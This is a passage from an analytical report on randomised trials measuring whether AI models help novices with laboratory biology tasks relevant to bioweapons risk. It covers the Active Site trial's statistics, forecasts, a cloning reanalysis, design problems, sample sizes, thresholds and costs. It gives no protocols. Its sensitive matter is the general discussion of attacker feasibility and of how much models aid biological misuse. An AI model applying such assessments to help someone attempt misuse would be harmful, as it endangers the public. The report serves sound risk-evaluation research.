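| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
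| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the P value was 0.059. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the P value. They also tested four individual tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and four independent tests would produce at least one P value this low by chance about a fifth of the time.

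Other results for the cell culture task are more favourable to the models. The AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those in the AI arm succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those in the control arm (P = 0.025). Regular attendees are not a random sample, but almost equal numbers dropped out of each arm, so this probably did not distort the comparison much. On balance, the models probably helped with this task.

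Participants in the AI arm also got further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm than of the other arm reached each step, except the last one in cloning. These 22 comparisons are not independent, because the steps of each task come in sequence. If more people in the AI arm start a task, that arm will tend to stay ahead at every later step. A statistical model that treats each task as a whole puts the probability that access to AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

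Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI arm became somewhat less confident that the models were helping, while the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so the trial did not clearly reproduce the pattern that UK AISI noticed. In the AI arm, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have led to better advice.

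### Pooling the tasks

Success in the core sequence was much rarer than Hong and colleagues had assumed when they chose the sample size, so they had only nine successes to compare. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains why a gain on single tasks can disappear in the full sequence. Success requires passing all three tasks, which few participants do, so one or two lucky ones can change the result.

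The researchers therefore combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from rough assumptions about what is plausible and updates them with the data. The model allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between participants. It also treats the effects of AI on the tasks as related, so it pulls the estimate for each task towards the average across tasks. The results for cell culture, which had 95 successes, therefore inform the estimate for RNA measurement, which had 13.

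For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside this interval. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimated multiplier is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

These figures deserve less weight than a planned result, because Hong and colleagues chose the method after the planned comparison proved uninformative. They tried four versions of the model and kept the one that best predicted data left out of the calculation, though all four gave similar pooled estimates. A more serious weakness is that more than three-quarters of the 279 successes behind the estimate come from pipetting and cell culture, the two easiest tasks. It is an assumption that the same benefit extends to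 harder tasks.

So 1.42 is a reasonable best guess but not a demonstration of uplift. The top of the interval is more useful because it suggests that mid-2025 models did not triple novices' success at typical laboratory tasks, even though the same generation of models more than tripled novices' accuracy on written questions in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast for the core sequence was 12% in the control arm and 27% in the AI arm. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

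The trial is strong evidence that novices succeeded less often than forecasters expected, but much weaker evidence that AI helped them less than expected in relative terms. The forecast success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI arm instead of four, a difference far too large for chance to explain. But the forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which is within the trial's interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62.

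The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Their medians were 30% without AI and 40% with it, compared with 8% and 16% for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the gap may be partly due to chance. It is still surprising that the people who knew the work best gave beginners the highest chance of success.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The forecasters thus expected the risk of an outbreak to rise by a smaller factor than success in the laboratory, presumably because an attacker faces many other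 obstacles.

### Missing skill or wrong advice?

At first, the weak result and the coding of the cloning task both seemed to support the idea that novices lacked hands-on skill. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, a problem they could solve on a screen, where a model ought to be most useful. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials, the researchers had coded 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part.

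*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that undermines this reading. Rodriguez and colleagues went through participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. The researchers therefore recoded all participants by the DNA they had used in their last attempt.

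By that measure, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right combination but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part to 41%.

The recoding also changes the stage at which people are counted as failing. Under the original coding, four of the 48 people who requested materials but did not complete the task failed because they chose the wrong materials, and 44 failed at later stages. Under the new coding, 31 of the 48 had an approach that could not have worked, and the other 17 failed with one that could have.

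Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be "as high as" 41%. Some of the 31 might have failed at the bench even with the right approach. The 29 had already solved a problem that the others had not, so they may also have been unusually capable, and likely to do better at the bench too. The true rate for the whole group is therefore probably between 21% and 41%.

The participants' failures were then due partly to the models' advice, not just to their own lab skills. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for cloning, and UK AISI found in its own tests that models struggled to put pieces of DNA together in the right order. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Novices today might therefore start lab work with a workable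 approach much more often.

If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, roughly 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% in the control arm. This estimate is optimistic, for the reasons above, and it concerns only one task. The recoded counts cover only the AI arm, so they do not show whether the models misled people more often than web searches did. Better advice is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but only a new trial could measure it.

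### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The reanalysis bears on a disagreement about what stops novices. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compared the Active Site trial with the March 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues and concluded that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The popularity of YouTube fits that view, since a video can show a technique that text describes badly. But the commentary appeared before the reanalysis, and many of the laboratory failures, at least in cloning, now look intellectual too.

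Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile work take days to learn with supervision, or weeks without. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so society should not count on inexperience for protection. (Mak is also an author of the reanalysis, so the two pieces are not fully independent.)

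Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn basic skills, citing the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biology competition each year. But most of these people had teachers and equipped laboratories, so their success is weak evidence that someone working alone could learn the same skills.

The Active Site control arm is a better test, because its members had no teacher and no AI. More than half of them succeeded at cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that such skills require direct mentorship. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Across both arms, 95 participants reached that stage, but only 23 of them succeeded at virus production. Some of the others may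 have run out of time, since the whole trial allowed 156 hours.

Jia and colleagues are right that tacit knowledge is not a single barrier. The trial suggests that determined beginners can overcome the easier parts in weeks, but there is little evidence about the harder parts. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, where expert judgement would probably matter most.

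Physical skill would matter less if someone else did the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that AI systems have already planned and run physical experiments by themselves. A trial in which novices do everything by hand cannot measure the risk from delegating or automating the work.

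No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results yet. The same review, from September 2026, still cites the Active Site trial as its evidence on laboratory tasks. Active Site intends to repeat the trial, and one of its senior authors, writing for METR, wants a new one about every six months. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a repeat in 2026, the median forecast for the AI arm was 7%, only slightly above the 5.2% in 2025. The forecasters answered before the reanalysis showed how many people had started laboratory work with an approach that could not work.

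## Disputes about what the trials show

Access to models more than tripled novices' accuracy on written biology questions, but a large trial found no clear gain in the laboratory. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on either result. Paskov and colleagues give the fullest account of what can go wrong. In July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was still running, they interviewed 16 of the 53 people they had approached with experience of uplift trials. The interviews covered 16 studies, which had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Seven concerned worst-case misuse. The researchers do not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons.

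This is an insiders' account, since some of its authors also worked on the RAND and Active Site trials. Only one interviewee came from an AI company, although these companies run many of the misuse trials, so the account may omit problems specific to their work.

### Nine problems and their remedies

Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. Construct validity is how well a trial represents what researchers want to study. A trial that uses cell culture to represent weapon-making has poor construct validity if the two call for different skills. Internal validity concerns cause and effect within the trial. If people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot, the difference between the arms no longer measures what the model adds. External validity is how well a result holds for other people, places and times. For example, a result from paid students may not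 hold for a more determined attacker.

They also judge how far each problem comes from language models. Four are ordinary trial problems that language models make more frequent or severe. Another four have precedents in other fields, but the usual solutions no longer work well. Only one, the risk that the model changes during the trial, has almost no precedent.

| Problem | Validity at risk | Specific to language models? | Main remedies |
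|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: does the task represent the harm? | Construct | No, but worse | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Controls: what should the comparison group have? | Construct | Partly | Common conventions for control groups |
| Recruitment: are these the right people? | External | No, but worse | Natural experiments; later statistical adjustment |
| AI literacy: how well do participants use AI? | Internal, external | Partly | Measuring skill; training |
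| Intervention fidelity: does the model stay the same? | Construct, internal | Yes | Guaranteed access to fixed versions |
| Interference: does AI help reach the control arm? | Internal | Partly | Blocking, monitoring and separating the arms |
| Expectancy effects: do participants' hopes affect their work? | Internal, external | Partly | Blinded graders; later statistical adjustment |
| Documentation: can outsiders tell what happened? | External | No, but worse | Confidential access for reviewers |
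| Interpretation: does the result apply to other models and times? | External | No, but worse | Shared tasks and baselines; fuller reporting |

One interviewee worried that the artificial networks in a hacking study were too unlike real ones for the uplift to matter. A shared library of tasks would let researchers share the work of designing realistic tasks and compare results. But widely shared tasks can leak, as happened when participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues found test questions online.

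Recruitment is hard even when suitable people exist and are willing to take part. A researcher who wanted to study lawyers settled for law students because lawyers' time cost too much. One proposed remedy is the natural experiment. Companies often release products in stages, and the order in which customers get access can sometimes stand in for random assignment. This may work for productivity research but not for misuse, because no responsible developer would release a model it suspected was dangerous to see whether attacks increased, and attacks are too rare to measure a change.

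Poor documentation makes it hard to learn from other people's trials. An interviewee complained that readers often can't tell from developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving trusted reviewers the sensitive details and the public a summary, with an expert board to advise on the risks. Hong and colleagues describe such a board at Active Site. Its specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security approved publication after assessing the risks, though two of the trial's funders also had seats.

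The choice of control group has become harder because AI does not replace just one older tool. Programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so researchers studying the assistants must decide which earlier tools the control group may use. Some researchers now give the control group AI as well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with ten novices in each group, in which the control group used another AI model. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so it is reasonable to ask what it adds to models that people can already get.

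If developers compare each new model only with the last one, each increase in uplift may look small while the total rises steeply. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. A trial with two control groups, one with only the internet and one with an existing model, would measure both the increase and the total, but it would need about 50% more participants than a trial with one control group.

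Researchers can deal with differences in AI skill by testing participants beforehand, spreading skilled users evenly between the arms, or training everyone. Active Site trained all participants before assigning them to arms, so the training cannot explain a difference between the arms. However, four hours of training may not have been enough.

Interference is also manageable, at least in a laboratory. Active Site blocked AI tools for the control arm and put the arms in separate rooms. Only four of the 76 people in the control arm later admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Paskov and colleagues note that bonuses for success make participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

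Expectancy effects are harder to remove, because participants know whether they have a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues ask whether researchers should treat these effects as a distortion or as part of realistic use. For misuse, the answer seems to differ between the arms. A real attacker with a chatbot would also know they had one, so the measured uplift should include any confidence it gives them. But a real attacker without one would not be disappointed by a random assignment. If that disappointment discourages people in the control arm, the trial overstates uplift, and blinded graders cannot correct for that.

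The problem most specific to language models is that a developer can change the model partway through a trial without telling anyone. One interviewee's team planned a study around a model that could run code, then found that it was refusing many more requests and that they could no longer get the earlier version. A change that reaches only some participants makes the comparison within the trial less reliable. The comparison is still valid if everyone in the AI arm gets the change at once, but the result then describes a product that changed during the trial. This happened openly in the Active Site trial, where participants gained access to GPT-5 and then, in the last week, to Claude Opus 4.1. Only developers can guarantee a fixed version, so independent researchers depend on their cooperation.

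### Too few participants

Paskov and colleagues leave out a fourth kind of validity because most of their interviewees' problems didn't involve it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes it as "statistical conclusion validity", meaning whether the statistical evidence is strong enough to support the claim. Misuse trials often lack it, and the Active Site trial shows that this can happen even with a careful plan.

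Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence of laboratory tasks. They wanted 90% power. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two arms, a depends on the significance test, and b depends on the desired power. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, a is 1.645, and for 90% power, b is 1.282. The formula then gives about 72 people per arm, close to the 75 that Hong and colleagues planned.

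Only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded. Suppose that the model had doubled this to 13.2%, and that researchers wanted 80% power with the more usual two-sided test at 5%. Then a is 1.96 and b is 0.842, so

n = 7.85 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 318.

The trial would have needed about 640 people in total instead of 153. To meet both stricter standards, a significance threshold of 0.005 and 95% power, it would have needed about 800 people in each arm.

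The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on how many people succeed without help. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 20% to 40% takes about 80 people per arm, but a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. The more closely a task resembles a difficult real project, the larger the trial must be to detect the same relative effect. The Los Alamos researchers advise choosing a task that almost nobody can do unaided, but this works only if the model raises the success rate by many percentage points.

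Hong and colleagues calculated after the trial that they had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. At the observed control rate of 6.6%, these odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% in the AI arm. So the trial had about a one in four chance of missing an increase from 6.6% to 17%. Active Site says the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which is fair if "large" means roughly a tripling or more.

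Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by scoring partial progress or by having each person work both with and without the model. Scoring partial progress weakens construct validity, because someone who completes more steps of a failed project has still failed. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to measure the control rate in advance. Researchers would then know before they start whether their trial can answer the question, though the trial would still need as many people.

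### Novices or experts?

The largest laboratory trial tested novices, which critics argue is the wrong group. Experts can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, so they should benefit from a better model sooner than novices do. A developer who waits for novices to succeed would therefore recognise the risk late. Many past attackers were also not novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

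The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would want to cause mass deaths. That would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. Novices would then pose the greater danger unless an expert were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. But if a novice's chance of completing a whole project is close to zero, an expert's could easily be thousands of times higher. This threshold also holds only if both groups would do equal harm when they succeeded, which is doubtful.

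There is little evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. In OpenAI's trial, experts improved more than students, but only the experts had a version of the model without refusals. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign that biology experience changed the effect of AI on participants' cell culture work, but all the participants were close to the novice end of the scale. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, while experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If so, a trial that counts only successes could miss the experts' gain, so researchers should also record how long participants take.

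Experts plausibly provide an early warning, but they may not for some tasks. A model that supplies knowledge experts already have would help novices first. Anthropic saw a hint of this when teams with a general biologist did better than teams with a specialist, though only six teams took part.

Expert trials are also harder to run. METR points out that experts are difficult to recruit, that nobody has settled how to score novel research, and that such work needs closer oversight. It wants researchers to start piloting designs now. Experts also differ widely, so two small groups may be unequal from the start. Comparing each expert's work with and without the model would solve this for written tasks. This works less well in a laboratory, because someone who learns a technique with the model's help keeps the skill after losing access to the model.

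The right participants for a trial depend on the capability threshold it is meant to test. A threshold about people with basic technical backgrounds calls for novices, and one about novel weapons calls for experts. People in between, who have some training but lack a particular piece of knowledge, have been neglected, though a few trials have started to define this group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack planning. For the biological part, they recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Active Site instead excluded people with more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques.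 Both trials called for non-experts, but a biology graduate who had hardly worked in a laboratory could have joined only the Active Site trial.

### Do trials understate or overstate the risk?

A trial's results depend on the participants as well as the model, and the participants may use the model badly. Active Site's participants could not study outside the sessions, and they earned an hourly wage with a completion bonus. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use a model well. METR adds that other people may later build tools that make the same model more useful. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

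Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluding from a set of examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. RAND published their report a year after its own trial had found no benefit. The two findings are compatible because the trial used older models that often refused to help. But the examples have no control arm, so they don't measure how much a motivated user would gain.

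The evidence that participants used the AI poorly is also mixed. Commentators often cite the 40% of Active Site's AI arm who never uploaded a picture. Yet people who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). The trial therefore does not support the idea that more pictures would have brought more success. It does not prove that pictures are useless either, because people may have uploaded them mainly when their cells were already dying.

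User skill may also matter less as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. If a newer model can give good answers to a beginner's unclear questions, a trial with untrained users comes closer to measuring its full ability. Scale AI concluded from the trial on written biology tasks that a model's capability does not determine risk by itself, because much depends on how people use it. That is true of any one model, but how much depends on use can change from one generation to the next.

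The opposite criticism is that trials make the work too easy by leaving out steps such as getting materials and avoiding detection. Real attackers would fail more often, so trial success rates overestimate their chances.

A trial that leaves out steps exaggerates the number of extra successes, but it may understate the relative effect. Suppose that a model doubles success in the laboratory from 10% to 20%, and that only one person in ten can get the materials, with or without the model. If the two steps are independent, overall success rises from 1% to 2%. The risk ratio is still 2, but the gain is 1 percentage point instead of 10. If the model also doubles people's chance of getting the materials, overall success rises from 1% to 4%, and a trial of the laboratory step alone would show only half the true risk ratio.

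Some features of the design could exaggerate even the ratio. For example, no participant in either arm could ask another person for help, online or by email. A real attacker without a model might ask for such help, and would then gain less from having a model.

Other simplifications have the opposite effect. Jia and colleagues note that many laboratory protocols tolerate a fair amount of error, so some adequate work may fail under strict pass marks.

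METR thinks nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and that further trials should investigate this directly. One way would be to give a third group several weeks of training with the models. If that group did no better than people with four hours of training, the argument that participants used the models poorly would be much weaker. Trials could also test whether models help with the omitted steps at all, since, as in the example above, the difficulty of those steps alone cannot change the ratio.

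### What an old null result is worth

Active Site held the last session of its trial on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. According to METR, developers released four new leading models while the trial was running. A trial of this size cannot easily keep up with such frequent releases.

A null result goes out of date faster than a positive one, because later models will probably help novices at least as much as earlier ones did, unless new safeguards prevent it. The reanalysis of the cloning task suggests that even if a model does not help novices, its successors might. The mid-2025 result is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

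The control arm's results are still useful because its participants had no AI, so new models do not make them obsolete. METR regards this baseline as one of the trial's main contributions because experts had disagreed widely about what beginners can do unaided. The trial also shows that a model can get an excellent score on a virology test yet produce little or no measurable gain in the laboratory. This is a reason not to treat the higher scores of 2026 models as proof of uplift, even though those models are clearly better.

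The baseline will also become outdated, though more slowly, as AI spreads into ordinary search and people become more familiar with chatbots. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed distinguished how well people can use a model today from how well they will use it a few years after its release, when they have had more practice. Readers of trials often confuse the two. Developers deciding on a release need to know the second, but a trial measures only the first.

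METR's solution is to use its proposed twice-yearly trials to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. This would work best with several trials of models at different levels of capability, so that researchers could see how laboratory success rises with benchmark scores. So far they have only one large laboratory trial, which is not enough to show a trend.

The plan also assumes that developers can correct a mistake. If a trial finds a danger after release, the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards. METR acknowledges that this does not apply to irreversible releases. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model such as Beam, its developer can't recall it, so a trial six months later comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

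### Why no size of uplift counts as dangerous

Even a perfect trial would not settle how much uplift is too much. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Developers' commitments use words such as "significantly", and the numbers some have chosen are hard to compare because Anthropic's warning signs were ratios of average scores and OpenAI's was an absolute score.

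Gupta and colleagues propose calling uplift "material" if it is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and amounts to at least 10% of the measurement scale. In their trial, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in the four CBRN fields. Some had the model from the start, some never had it, and others wrote a plan without it on the first day and revised that plan with it on the second. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. To count as material, the uplift had to appear in both new and revised plans.

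Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat of the test. The rule led to a clear decision, which most trials do not. Specialists judged some of the model's instructions to be expert-level in all four fields, including the three where the plans fell short, so expert-level advice did not reliably produce much better plans.

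The rule has weaknesses, though. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time. Requiring uplift in both new and revised plans could also miss a model that helps a lot with one and not at all with the other. In at least one field, the two results were significant but had opposite signs.

Requiring an increase of at least 10% of the scale also works badly for rare events. If a model raised the chance of success from 1% to 8%, the eightfold increase would not count as material because it is only 7 percentage points. The doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% in the power calculation would not count either. A rule based on ratios has the opposite weakness, since it gives the same weight to a rise from one in a million to five in a million as to a rise from 10% to 50%.

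Uplift is only one part of the danger, so no choice of scale can settle the matter. The expected harm also depends on how many people would try, how likely they would be to succeed without the model, what other obstacles they would face and how much damage they would do. The same doubling could be trivial if nobody wanted to attempt the project and disastrous if hundreds did. Trials measure only one of these factors, the chance of success without a model, and only in part.

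The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected show how uncertain the rest is. Before learning Active Site's results, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more. Their median estimate was higher if novices did better in a future trial, at 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did. These figures are informed guesses, but they at least connect a trial result to the harm people care about.

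Someone would still have to decide whether a model's benefits justify an extra percentage point of risk, which no trial can determine. Developers can, however, state in advance which result would lead to which safeguard. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed made a similar suggestion, that researchers ask decision-makers and specialists before a trial what its possible results would mean, and register the answers. A threshold chosen this way may turn out to be wrong, but nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

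## What a trial costs and how many have been run

Few organisations have run uplift trials. A literature review from May 2026 lists 11 relevant biology trials, but these cover only nine separate studies, because the RAND and OpenAI trials each included people at two levels of experience and are listed twice. The review leaves out Meta's attack-planning trial with Llama 3, Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, the UK AI Security Institute's study of protocol writing, and the trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights. Adding these four gives at least 13 biology studies with a comparison group. The total would be higher if each of Anthropic's repeated trials on successive models counted separately.

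Only three of the 13 trials compared people doing laboratory work. Two had 8 and 10 participants, and the Active Site trial had 153, almost 90% of the three trials' total.

Any public count of uplift trials is too low. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners in the summer of 2025, nine were public, four were under review, and three will probably never appear. If the same share of biology trials stays unpublished, 13 public ones imply about 16 in total. The true number is probably higher, because AI companies have strong reasons to keep results private and the interviews included only one of their employees. Other trials have been mentioned publicly without results, such as the uplift trial with novices in Meta's documentation for Llama 4.

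The 13 studies also don't all address the same question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. It also recommends separating results by users' level of expertise. Even with only two levels, novice and expert, there are ten combinations. The published trials cover some of these several times and others, such as physical work by experts, not at all.

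### The price of the largest trial

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's dedicated work for over a year, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, in an account for METR. That is about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, or 148 hours each, so the trial cost about $84 per participant-hour.

The core team of four also had a lot of help. The paper has 12 authors, and blinding required more people. An independent statistician assigned participants to the arms, two coordinators collected samples but did not help score them, and a three-person committee judged who had attended enough sessions. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at six AI developers and several laboratory suppliers. Righetti does not break down the $1.9 million, so that figure may exclude the value of some of this help.

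For comparison, Righetti gives estimated costs for two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. So a benchmark can cost more to build than a trial costs to run, but a developer can reuse it on every new model for little extra money. Righetti responds that models beat most benchmarks within months, and that developers can no longer use a benchmark to rule out a danger once models outscore experts on it. That narrows the difference in cost per year but doesn't remove it, because developers can still use an old benchmark to compare a new model with the last one.

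Most of a trial's costs are fixed. Researchers have to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants whether they test one model or five. Once participants are in the laboratory, giving them another model adds little to the cost, which is why Active Site could easily add GPT-5 partway through its trial.

The drawback of this saving is that the trial cannot show what each model contributed, because participants could switch between them. To measure three models separately, researchers would need three AI arms, which could share one control arm. That requires four groups of participants instead of the six in three separate trials. Researchers would also have to choose the models before the trial ends. One university researcher told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers may ask why a study didn't try some other model, although trying it would mean recruiting a new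 group.

A trial large enough to give a clear answer would cost more than $1.9 million. Detecting a doubling of the success rate would take about 640 participants, which would cost about $8 million at Active Site's average cost per person. The total would be lower if most costs are fixed, but researchers would need more space or more time. Active Site already had to run separate morning and afternoon sessions to have enough workstations.

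Desk-based trials are probably much cheaper. Organisations seldom publish what they spend on them, but participants' time gives a rough idea of the scale. OpenAI's 100 participants took a median of about three hours, or roughly 300 hours in total. The 12 teams in RAND's main comparison had up to 2,880 hours in total, and Active Site's participants spent about 22,600 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, participants' pay would be about $30,000 for OpenAI's trial and at most $288,000 for RAND's, excluding the cost of designing the tasks and paying specialists to grade the work.

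Organisations can save money by testing people they already employ, as Meta did. Most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues were hourly staff, and volunteer engineers also helped with the study.

Even a laboratory trial is a trivial expense for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing, and the Active Site trial cost about 0.01% of that. The same trial would cost a company with revenue of $10 million a year almost a fifth of its annual revenue, which matters for the legal question of whether the burden is excessive.

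### Trials and release schedules

Large developers have less time to spare than money. Righetti writes that they typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. In Active Site's trial, the sessions alone took eight weeks, and four new leading models came out during that time.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, suggests a somewhat longer period for testing. Providers of general-purpose AI models can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the part on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agree to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

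Twenty business days is four weeks, about half the time that Active Site's participants spent in the laboratory. The Code gives this figure as an example of a minimum, and the appropriate time depends partly on how new the method is, so a developer could justify a much longer period for a laboratory trial.

Anthropic gave the experts in its desk-based trial of Opus 4.5 four days to write a protocol. A developer could plausibly run and grade a trial like this within 20 business days if it already had a task, a grading rubric and a list of willing participants, but probably not if it were starting from nothing.

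If a trial finds a danger, building safeguards takes more time. Righetti estimates that recent filters for questions about weapons took teams of engineers months to develop, and advises companies to build such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Otherwise, a developer would have to delay release or leave the model poorly protected while engineers worked on the filters.

Explaining a trial's result can take even longer. Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis of the Active Site trial in November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session.

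### Shared trials and the shortage of skilled staff

The six-monthly trials that Righetti proposes would be scheduled independently of model releases, and each would test several models together. AI companies could pay for the trials jointly, or government AI institutes could run them. If decision-makers needed constant evidence for a time, researchers could run a continuous trial and recruit new participants as new models came out.

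Sharing trials would make the cost manageable for most of the companies involved. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter for the European Commission assumed its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million, or $380,000 each if ten providers split it equally, which is about the estimated cost of the Virology Capabilities Test. Signatories of the Code already acknowledge the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Smaller companies can also ask the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, for help arranging independent evaluations.

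Righetti argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, especially good trial organisers, and that money matters less. The same account advertises jobs at Active Site, so it is not neutral on this point, but interviews by Paskov and colleagues support the claim. When they asked practitioners to suggest others with experience of uplift trials, practitioners in later rounds often gave names already on their list of 53 people. Ten of the 16 people they interviewed had worked on only one trial.

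The proposed schedule of two trials a year would be hard for this small group to meet. If one trial takes a team over a year, the schedule would require several teams or much faster preparation. Righetti expects later trials to take less time because Active Site has already solved many of the practical problems.

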